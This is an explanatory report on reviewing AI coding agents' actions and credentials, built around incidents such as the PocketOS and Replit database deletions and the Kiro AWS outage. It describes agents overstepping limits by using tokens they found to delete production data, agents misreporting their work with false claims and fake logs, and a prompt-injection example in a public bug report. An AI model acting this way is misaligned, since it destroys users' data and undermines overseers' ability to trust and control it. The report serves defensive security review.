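# Security Review of AI Coding Agents' Actions and Credentials

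## What coding agents do besides changing code

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop. A developer types a request, such as fixing a bug or tidying up a project, and the agent searches files, edits them, runs programs and reads the results until it has an answer. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used such agents, and a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did.

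Software teams check agents' code much as they have long checked other code before adopting it. But an agent's commands can also delete files in cloud storage, read passwords or change who may log in, and these actions may leave no trace in the code. Security review of actions and credentials therefore examines what the agent did through its tools and what the keys and passwords it could access allowed it to do.

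### The loop, the tools and the keys

On its own, a language model only produces text. It can suggest a list of steps, but the user then has to carry them out one by one, as Granados (2026) complains in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. To carry out steps itself, the model needs a harness, the program around it that runs its tool calls, returns the results and keeps the history. Willison's *How coding agents work* defines a tool as a function that the harness makes available to the model.

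*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's agent runs. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends the resulting text to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the text and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. One request can lead to hundreds of calls, and the final message may be a single sentence about a file the agent added. The whole run, from request to final message, is a session.

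Course slides from UT Austin divide each step into three layers: the model picks the next step, the harness checks its policy and routes the call, and the operating system or an outside service does the work. The model's text changes nothing until the harness acts on it, so the harness is a natural place to record the agent's calls. But a single call can start a script that does a thousand things, so a record of calls can miss much of what the agent changed.

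The most powerful tool in most agents is the shell, the text interface for giving commands to a computer. It lets an agent run nearly anything the developer could type. Other tools reach outside systems such as databases, cloud services and ticket trackers, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP "server" is a program that offers tools; the harness connects to it and passes the list to the model. By July 2026 developers were downloading the main software kits for MCP almost half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). The Model Context Protocol specification warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and requires the user's consent before any call, but the protocol cannot enforce this. A harness's own protection may not extend to these tools either. Codex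 limits which files and network addresses its shell tool can reach, but Bolin notes that MCP tools fall outside those limits and have to supply their own.

Most outside systems require a credential, which is any token, key, password or role that the system accepts as proof that the caller may act. A credential's grant is the full set of operations it permits. Developers' machines hold many credentials in configuration files, environment variables (named values that running programs can read) and the saved logins of cloud tools. According to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software-security nonprofit, many developers let their agents run with automatic approval, so the agents operate with the developers' full permissions.

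Teams commonly keep a staging copy of a system, for trying things out, alongside the production system that customers use. Sometimes only an address or a token determines which one a command reaches, so a command that is harmless in staging can be ruinous if it runs in production.

The code itself reaches the shared repository, which stores a project's files and their history, more slowly, through a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes. A reviewer reads the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new files, and accepts or refuses it. The code-hosting company GitHub publishes a ten-minute routine for this review in *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*. The reviewer looks over the list of files, looks for weakened tests, searches for duplicated functions, traces one critical path through the code, checks any workflow that feeds untrusted text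 to a model, and asks for a test that fails without the change. This is good advice for reviewing code, but no step has the reviewer open the record of the agent's session.

### Five kinds of operational action

An agent takes an operational action when it reads, changes or sends something by any means other than the code change it offers for review. It helps to sort these actions by their effects. Several of the examples below come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which draw on the company's own use of its agent. Some were only attempts, stopped by a permission checker, a program that allows or blocks actions in place of a human.

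- Reading secrets. An agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Reading a password alters nothing, so this kind is easy to overlook, but the value now sits in the session history, which the harness sends to the model again with every further query.
- Changing outside state. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a delete for branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the local copies.
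- Sending data out. An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent's fallback was to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- Changing permissions or settings. Asked to set up read-only access to billing data, an agent reached for a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.
- Starting other agents or jobs. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, describe an agent that detected a runaway process on an overloaded machine and then launched more background servers. A new job can go on working long after the call that started it has returned.

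One command can belong to two kinds at once. Posting a token to a website, for example, both reads a secret and sends it out. Wu and colleagues divided actions differently when they surveyed 203 developers, using seven types and separating customer data from secrets. Among their respondents, 21% often approved reads of secrets without close review, the lowest share for any type. The highest share was 36%, for actions involving the internet, outside interfaces and connected tools. Lax review is a concern there because many of these actions change outside state or send out data.

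Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed 16,586 user reports of problems with AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures that occurred during ordinary work, without an attacker. Of these, 134 involved destructive operations, 100 involved bypassing explicit access limits, and 44 involved leaked secrets. Because people file reports after something has gone wrong, the counts help identify types of harm but are a poor guide to the risk in any one session.

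### An invented example: the artifact cleanup

The session in this example is an invention, though every step in it resembles something in the real incidents.

A developer asks a coding agent to delete a login service's old build artifacts, the packaged files that the build system produces each time it compiles the software. The agent edits two lines of the service's configuration so that future artifacts expire sooner, and commits the edit. The existing artifacts are in cloud storage, outside the repository, and the agent's own login doesn't let it delete anything there. So it reads a secrets file in the project folder, finds a deployment token that the team uses to release new versions, and uses it to delete every stored object whose name matches a pattern.

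The pattern matches 11 old artifacts of the login service and 3 objects that belong to another team. The agent opens a pull request with the two changed lines and reports that the cleanup is done.

The developer had allowed the deletion of the login service's old artifacts, which was the authorized scope of the task. The token's grant was wider, as the loss of the 3 objects shows. That loss is a side effect, meaning a change, disclosure or sensitive read beyond what the task called for.

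### Is it enough to review the diff?

Many competent reviewers would open this pull request, see that its two lines are correct, and merge it. Reading the diff carefully shows a reviewer everything that matters if all lasting effects of an agent's work end up in the repository, a person reviews them there before they take effect, and the diff shows what authority the agent used.

Some coding agents can do little except propose code, so the diff is a decent summary of their work. According to GitHub's documentation, its Copilot cloud agent can push to only one branch, cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and works behind a firewall that restricts its internet access. By default, workflows (automatic jobs that test or deploy code) wait until a person with write access approves them.

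An agent's actions can have lasting effects outside the repository. In the cleanup example, the most lasting effect was the loss of 14 objects from storage. Real cases can take longer to surface. In one case collected by Al Hasan and Biswas, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a small development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and duplicated existing services. The developer noticed six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived for something that should have cost about $30. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of agents that overstep their task, reports that agents made unintended changes to function bodies in up to 59.33% of cases, which a reviewer could spot in the diff. The same agents needlessly exhausted their environment's resources in up to 35.17% of cases, which the diff would not show.

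A pull request holds back only code, so review could not prevent the loss of the objects. They were gone before anyone opened the two-line change, and refusing to merge it would not bring them back. Even for code, a setting determines whether workflows wait for human approval before running on the agent's changes. They wait by default, but in March 2026 GitHub began letting repository administrators skip this approval, while warning that workflows may have access to tokens and secrets (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

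A diff is weakest as evidence of what authority an agent used. It compares two states of a repository, so it can be identical whether or not the agent used a credential such as a deployment token. Commit metadata helps a little. GitHub signs Copilot's commits and lists the developer who requested the work as co-author, which shows who asked for the change but not which credentials the agent used.

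The agent should list its outside actions in the pull request, but such a list is more output from the same model. Al Hasan and Biswas count 86 incidents in which an agent claimed to have done something with no evidence that it had, and 53 in which it forged the evidence, for example with fake logs. A reviewer needs an audit record, which is a stored account of the action written by something other than the model.

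Reviewing only the diff could be enough if every agent were confined to changing code, but safety would then depend on the confinement. Somebody would still have to check which tokens the agent could reach, which addresses it could contact and which settings an administrator has since loosened, none of which appears in the diff. GitHub does not rely on the diff alone, and links to the session log in the message of every commit its agent makes.

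Wu and colleagues' survey found no sign that developers who carefully review their agents' code are also more careful about the agents' actions. Of the respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, which is not a significant difference. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

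### Four causes of harmful actions

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. In overeager behavior, the agent works toward the user's goal but takes a step the user would not approve, such as using a credential it happened to find. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, such as by treating a shared resource as a test resource or someone else's branch as its own. Injected instructions are commands that an attacker plants in a file, web page or tool output to make the agent serve the attacker's purposes. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own.

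When Anthropic drew up this list, it had examples of overeager behavior and honest mistakes from internal testing, but wrote that it did not currently see misaligned models in practice. Events at OpenAI have made misalignment harder to dismiss. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by September 26, 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity". Training may be partly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that when OpenAI investigated an intrusion by its models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it found that some agents in training had received rewards after exploiting their environment when their proper tools failed.

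The labels are hard to apply to individual cases, however. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that was asked to update a trading app. When it failed to get free tokens for a test, it paid the fees from a wallet it was not authorized to use. The tokens had little real-world value. OpenAI lists the case among its misalignment reports, but the agent was doing its assigned task, and "overeager" fits at least as well by Anthropic's definitions. When users complained that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted their files, the company attributed it to an "honest mistake", according to a headline in the AI Incident Database.

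Any of the four causes could explain the cleanup example. The name pattern may have been broader than the agent's text suggested, which would be a mistake. The agent may have listed the other team's objects, labeled them as stale and deleted them too, which would be overeager. It may have followed an instruction planted in a file, or the model may have had a goal of its own. The same 14 deletions occurred in every case. The team has to restore the 3 lost objects if it can, replace the token, and find out why a credential for releasing the login service could be used to delete another team's files. It can do all of this before it knows the cause. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to prevention, where the defense is to block the action whatever the cause.

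The cause of the deletions matters later, when investigators decide how widely to look and what to fix. If a planted instruction led to the deletions, every other session that read the file containing it is suspect. But to find that instruction, investigators first have to establish what the agent read and what it did next.

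## Permissions broader than the task

In the cleanup example, an agent deleted another team's files using a token that someone had created for releasing a login service. The storage system allowed this because the token permitted the operation, and it does not check why a token was created. A credential that grants more access than the task needs is over-scoped.

### Grant, need and use

Measuring how far an agent's permissions exceed its task requires comparing three sets of permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) represents a permission as an operation paired with the resource it acts on, such as deleting one particular object.

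- The grant, G, is every permission the credential carries.
- The need, N, is every permission the task requires.
- The use, U, is every permission the agent exercised with that credential during the session.

A credential is over-scoped for a task when it grants actions (G) beyond those the task needs (N). In the cleanup example, the task needed 11 deletions, but the agent used the credential to make 14 (U). The token also permitted other actions, such as releasing a new version of the service. The 3 unneeded deletions are the side effect, and the granted actions that were neither needed nor used are unused excess.

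A credential can also be too narrow, like the agent's own login in the example, when N contains something that G lacks.

Because N depends on the task, a credential that is over-scoped for one task may not be for another. *SkillScope* (2026) makes the same point about packaged agent skills, where one action can be necessary for one request and excessive for another. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an assistant connected to GitHub through a classic access token with the broad "repo" scope. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in any repository the user can access. To summarize one repository's open issues, the assistant needs two read-only tools in that repository. To fix a failing build, it also needs to write code, so the excess is smaller even though the token is the same.

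A review that compares only two of the three sets will miss something. Comparing grant with need would show the cleanup team that other people's files were at risk, but not that the agent had deleted three of them. Comparing use with need would reveal those deletions. But if the agent had deleted only the 11 artifacts, that comparison would have shown nothing wrong, and the token would still be in the secrets file for the next session. Cloud tools compare grant with use when they recommend removing unused permissions. After the cleanup, such a tool would count the permission to delete another team's objects as in use, and keep it.

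### Why unused excess matters

Almost everyone has some permissions they don't use. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows over-privileged. On most days the excess causes no harm. That is a fair reason to leave it in place for a script that sends the same three requests every night, because tomorrow's use will look like today's. A coding agent chooses its operations anew in each session, so a history without harm is weaker evidence that the next session will be safe.

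*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who let their coding agents run commands without individual approval, in an environment that held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in production. Both were scratch tables that the developers had just made and meant to rebuild, so the team lost nothing, and a review that compared the access each agent used with the access its task needed would pass both sessions. But nothing between the agents and the database distinguished a scratch table from a critical one. Salomon and colleagues work at a security company and keep the underlying records confidential, so the case shows how such an exposure arises but is weak evidence of how common it is.

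The evidence is better on what leads agents to use more authority than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six tools could complete the task alone, but the ordinary ones returned temporary errors at first. Six of the models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios while at least one ordinary tool was still untried. This was much more common after ordinary tools had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in 5 scenarios, used one after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

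Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios with and without the errors. When every tool worked, the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B used a powerful tool in 6.1% of scenarios. With the errors, it used one before trying all the ordinary tools in 63.4%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 1.5%, usually stopping to report the failure instead. Labs have since released stronger models, so these rates are dated. But an agent is most likely to use its excess permissions just after it meets an error, and a credential that is too narrow causes such errors.

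### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 it rented its databases from Railway, a cloud hosting company, and its founder, Jer Crane, used Cursor, a coding tool with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24, a Friday. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

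1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. Without asking, it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk on which a database keeps its data.
3. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services.
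4. It sent a single request, volumeDelete, to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The whole thing took 9 seconds.
5. The volume held the production database. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they went too.

The most recent backup PocketOS could still recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database.

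More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It later recovered the data, which Crane announced in an April 27 post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports a "30-hour outage" and omits the recovery. In Crane's account, the 30 hours refer to his wait for an answer, and by then customers were already working from the old backup, with gaps in the data.

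Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It agrees with Crane's on the central facts: nobody had asked for a deletion, the agent found the token on the user's machine, and the API carried out the request immediately. The two accounts differ on the token and the backups.

According to Crane, Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each was "effectively root", meaning it had unrestricted control. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed. PocketOS's token had account scope, the widest kind, and the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Railway is correct that tokens could be limited by environment. An older copy of its *Public API Reference* already describes project tokens confined to one environment of one project.

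Crane has a better case on operations. In *API token read only access* (mariocodesforfun), a customer asked on Railway's forum for a read-only token and was told that a token inherits its user's access, so the way to get a weaker token was to invite a user with a weaker role. Railway's staff had also told another customer, in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working* (jjao), that the resources in question required an account token, so it was not unusual for PocketOS to hold one.

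On the backups, Crane could cite Railway's own documentation, which said, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The recovery supports Railway's account but doesn't make Crane wrong, because a business can't plan well around a copy that only the provider can restore, after days of not knowing whether it can.

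### What Railway changed

Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, but the agent used the API, which had no such delay. Within days Railway extended the delay to API deletions, as staff confirmed in the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* (sungkhum). It also delayed the deletion of backups.

The fix does not cover wiped volumes. A customer lost a production database in May 2026 by replacing its volume. The reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) offered the 48-hour restoration link only if the volume had been deleted rather than wiped. Railway's later guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

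Railway promised less about tokens. Abdelwahab wrote that the company would review how users create them. Railway's later instructions for agents advise choosing the narrowest token that does the job, and list the same three kinds of API token: account, workspace and project. Applications that connect through a browser login can get finer permissions, with viewer, member or admin access to the projects the user selects. Abdelwahab claims that an agent connected this way cannot "go rogue" because it has a fixed set of tools. That holds only while the agent keeps to those tools, and the PocketOS agent got its credentials from a file on disk.

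### Who could have prevented the loss?

Crane blames Cursor and Railway for PocketOS's data loss, while Railway's post focuses on the agent. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* stresses that the agent was allowed to work with production-level access, and a user on Railway's forum blamed the storage of a production key "in a random file". A reviewer can test each explanation by changing only the factor it emphasizes and asking whether PocketOS would still have lost its data.

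Nothing would have been lost if the agent had stopped at the credential mismatch and asked. But there was no simple way to make it do that. According to Crane, Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules already told the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked.

Cursor could have saved the data by checking the text of the agent's request and blocking it when it contained volumeDelete. Checking only which program the agent ran would not have revealed the deletion, because the agent used curl, which developers routinely use for harmless web requests. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that can stop calls that would destroy production environments, so the complaint is fair. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic.

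PocketOS could have kept the token off the machine, which would have stopped this request, provided no other usable credential was available. A narrower token is a less certain remedy, because custom domains presumably belong to production services, and a project token for production might still have permitted the deletion of a production volume. The stronger criticism of PocketOS concerns backups. A daily copy held outside Railway would not have stopped the deletion, but it would have cut the loss from three months of data to about a day, and PocketOS could have kept one without knowing what the token could do. Crane says the backup warning was buried in the documentation, but it was there, and another customer, tlonny, had raised the same worry well before the incident in the forum post *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*.

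Either of two changes available to Railway would have been enough to block the deletion or make it reversible. If the token had been limited to domain operations, the API would have refused the request. If the API had applied the 48-hour delay that Railway had already built for deletions in the dashboard, PocketOS could have undone the deletion the same afternoon. The delay is the most convincing of all these counterfactuals because it does not depend on what the agent was thinking, which tool sent the request or how the token got onto the disk.

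So any one of several parties could have prevented the loss alone, and the test doesn't show how to divide the blame among them. It does show which changes depend on the agent's judgment and which work whatever the agent does.

### Telling an agent not to act

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the coding agent of Replit, which hosts both the agent and the applications it builds. Fortune reports that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" barring changes to the production system. The agent deleted the production database anyway, with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually.

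No task needs permission to change production during a freeze. The agent still had permission to delete the production database, because the freeze existed only as an instruction in the text the model received. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode. Separating the databases removes the agent's permission to delete the production database.

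Instructions have some effect. In their tool experiment, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues told models to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after an error. For Qwen3.5-397B, the share of scenarios in which the model turned to a powerful tool too early fell from 38.4% to 9.9%, but the share in which it used one at any point fell only from 77.2% to 53.5%. GPT-5.2 did better, going from 16.0% to 4.8%. No combination of instructions and labels brought the figure to zero for any of the eight models. A remaining few percent may be tolerable when an agent is summarizing open issues, but not when it could delete a production database and a team runs thousands of sessions.

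An enforced restriction acts outside the model, blocking an operation at the system that would carry it out. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) states that an agent cannot misuse a credential that was withheld when its task was assigned, however it reasons. This is right as long as the credential does not appear in anything the agent can read. At PocketOS, nobody had issued the domain token to the agent, but the agent was able to read the token and use it.

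In May 2026, an enforced restriction kept a Railway customer's database from being deleted. The customer reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) that Railway's own agent had suspected a corrupted volume, erased it and suggested looking for a backup. Railway's automated reply pointed to the customer's screenshots, where both the removal and the replacement had the status "Discarded". The PocketOS agent had also deleted a volume to repair a fault, but Railway's agent can only stage a destructive change for a person to deploy, so the removal never took effect.

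Enforcement has to cover every route to the operation. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, Railway enforced its 48-hour delay on only one of two routes. An agent that can write its own requests could use the other, so the delay offered little protection.

### How far one credential reaches

A credential can let its holder do more damage than its list of permitted operations suggests, because some operations read or create further credentials. A reviewer can find its full reach by starting with the credential's own permissions, adding those of every credential that its holder could use them to read or create, and repeating this for each added credential until no new permissions appear. The result comes close to what Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa call effective authority, which is everything an agent can cause, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach.

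If a token works in both staging and production, a mistake about one can cause a loss in the other. According to Railway's *Public API*, an account token permits any API action the user may take, across all of that user's workspaces. If the user may create new tokens through the API, anyone holding the account token may do so too. A workspace token gives access to every project in the workspace, and Railway's *Access groups* advises treating it as administrator access.

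Some products don't let the owner narrow a credential's permissions. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) notes that a connection string for the database service Prisma Postgres lets its holder read and write the whole database, and that the owner cannot limit it to certain tables or make it read-only. The only way to restrict access in such a service is to keep a separate database for each environment. An agent that holds the production string can still mistake the production database for another one. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data.

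Backups protect against an agent's deletions only if the credential that can delete the data cannot also delete the backups. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes vaults that keep copies independently of the volume, so a customer can restore the data after the volume is gone. That separation does not protect against an agent whose credential can delete both. Railway's backup guide recommends daily dumps to a storage bucket, but its example creates the bucket in the customer's own project, where an account token could presumably delete it along with the rest of the project. The guide also allows for a store outside Railway, which is safer if its keys are not on the same machine as the account token. It also suggests that the backup job delete old dumps itself, which means the job's key can delete backups. A team that wants real separation would use a different credential for the cleanup.

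A company can issue a credential without knowing everything it gives access to. In October 2026 an attacker, who was not a customer's coding agent, broke into Railway's build system and read a credential that the build servers used. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), Railway intended the credential only for completing builds, such as storing finished packages, but an internal scheduling system also accepted it. Through that system the attacker read records of other builds, including secrets that customers had passed to them. The credential also gave access to a copy of Railway's source code. Like the domain token at PocketOS, it allowed more than intended, and only a test against the systems themselves would have revealed this.

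Railway revoked the credential that same evening, but the attacker already had the source code. The attacker found a second way in and decrypted secrets from as many as 100,000 workspaces. The next day Railway invalidated every user session and token it had issued.

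## Whose credentials the agent uses

Railway could not tell from the request that deleted PocketOS's data whether a person or an agent had sent it. To find out who took an action, a reviewer has to know whose identity the agent was using, which depends on how the team set up the agent's access.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that party may do what it asks. An agent can hold a valid token and still make a request its user has not authorized.

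### Three ways to give an agent an identity

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to use the developer's credential. The service it calls then records the developer's name. If the agent in the cleanup example had used a developer's login, the storage log would show 14 deletions by that developer. A reviewer could hold the developer responsible for starting the session, but couldn't tell from the log which deletions the developer typed and which the agent chose.

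A team can instead give the agent its own account, which the team can restrict or disable without locking out a person. The log then shows the agent's name but not who made the request. If twelve developers share the agent, a reviewer needs the harness's session history to find out which of them made it. The account may also have permissions that some of those developers lack, so a developer could get the agent to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. Somebody has to be responsible for the account, normally the team that set it up and chose its permissions.

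The remaining option is a delegated token, which identifies both the user and the agent. OAuth is a family of standards that lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password. One of them, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (2020), defines a token with a subject field for the user and an actor field for the program working on the user's behalf. The target system can check both parties' permissions and record that the agent deleted an object for a particular developer. A reviewer can then ask the developer what the task was, and ask the agent's operator why the agent did something else. But the target must support these tokens, and many services accept only a plain key. The two names also don't identify the task, so they would be the same for the 11 deletions the developer wanted and the 3 nobody wanted.

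All of this assumes the agent uses its intended identity. Once the agent in the cleanup example switched to the deployment token, the storage system would have recorded its actions under the deployment account, rather than under the developer's or the agent's identity.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably ensure that every consequential action can be traced to a person, stays within what that person delegated, and can be challenged afterwards.

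### Did the agent do it, or did the engineer's role allow it?

In mid-December 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, interrupted Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the operator's permissions, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

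Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The company did not discuss the deletion in its public reply, but it conceded that AI tools were involved by calling their involvement a coincidence.

The two sides also disagree about a second outage. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later said that the event had happened elsewhere in the company. The December outage is a better case to reason from because Amazon confirms it and disputes only the explanation.

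If the reported facts are right, the outage required both Kiro's choice to delete and the engineer's broad role. The role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair, and Kiro's plan would have ended in an error message if the role had not permitted the deletion. "The agent did it" and "the role allowed it" are therefore two parts of one explanation. They would be competing explanations if Kiro had used another credential to get around its permissions, or if the engineer had ordered the deletion, but neither side alleges that either happened.

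Amazon is right that the role would have let any tool do the same damage, but this doesn't show how likely a person would have been to delete a working environment in order to change it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, though The Decoder reports no figures to support this.

Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for production access, a safeguard that works regardless of what an agent chooses to do. But some engineers need broad roles, and if a company classifies the incident as user error, nobody has much reason to investigate why the agent chose deletion. Running the agent with the operator's credentials also makes that investigation harder, because the target system's access log would presumably show the same role whether the operator or the agent made the choice.

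### The confused deputy

An agent can also use its user's authority for somebody else's purposes. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes the general problem with a story from a company that sold computer time. The company kept its compiler in a system directory, and the compiler had permission to write files there because it stored usage statistics in one. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

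Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user did not have permission to write to it, but the compiler did. Because the request to open the file came from the compiler, the operating system allowed it, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was a deputy with authority from the company and instructions from the user. Its request did not show whose authority it was using, so the records were lost even though the operating system applied its rules correctly.

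Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to sort the new bug reports in a public repository. The agent has the developer's token, which also gives access to private repositories. A stranger without that access has written in one report that anyone investigating the bug must first paste a particular private file into a public comment. If the agent complies, the code host receives valid requests under the developer's name, and the stranger can read the file.

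Surapani and colleagues analyze planted instructions as untrusted content that an agent acts on with the user's authority. They point out that a tool such as an email inbox can both require permission to use and contain text by unknown authors. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls such instructions the main threat to coding agents, and lists malicious repositories, pull requests, version histories, instruction files and MCP responses as possible sources.

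Hardy's remedy was to have the user supply write permission along with the file name, so the compiler would never use its own authority on a user's file. This is harder to arrange for a language model. The compiler received the file name separately from its own program, whereas a model receives the developer's request and the stranger's bug report as one stretch of text. Surapani and colleagues propose checking, for each tool call, who delegated the authority and where the content that prompted the call came from. Software can look up the delegation, but tracing the content is much harder because anything the model has read may have influenced the call.

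A delegated token does not solve the problem either. It would correctly identify the developer and the agent, and leave out the stranger.

### How credentials reach an agent

A misled agent can misuse only the credentials it can get at, and these reach it by several routes.

- Environment variables pass from one program to the next. If a developer sets a token in a terminal and then starts an agent there, the harness normally receives a copy, and so does each command it runs. NVIDIA warns that even sandboxed programs, which run with restricted access to the machine, often inherit secrets this way.
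- Configuration files hold cloud logins, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and the passwords in a project's ".env" file. The harness has secrets of its own as well: Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code keeps its login session in a file in the user's home folder. Its sample settings forbid the agent to read ".env" files, but NVIDIA notes that a harness loses sight of what a program does once it has started, so a script might still open them.
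- Instruction files tell an agent about a project's conventions. Radware's *The New .env* reports finding live keys in them. The agent reads these files at the start of every session, so it receives the key without searching for anything.
- Command history is a file in which the shell saves what the developer has typed. A password typed into a command months ago may still be there in plain text.
- Stored approvals are commands that a user has told the harness to allow in future. If an approved command contained a password, the harness may have saved that too.

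### Passwords saved by "don't ask again"

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs most shell commands. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", the agent's harness saves the approval to a settings file in the project folder, according to Anthropic's documentation. Sometimes it saves a general pattern, such as any command starting with "npm test", and sometimes the exact command, including any password in it.

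In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported how often these passwords had ended up on public GitHub. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) and IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) give the counts below, except 426, which is the total minus the two figures above it.

| Where Apiiro found the secrets | Where they were spread | Secrets |
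|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 1,122 files | 1,379 |
| Older versions of that file only | 509 repositories | 734 |
| Shared settings files, agent transcripts and similar | | 426 |
| Total | 1,994 repositories | 2,539 |

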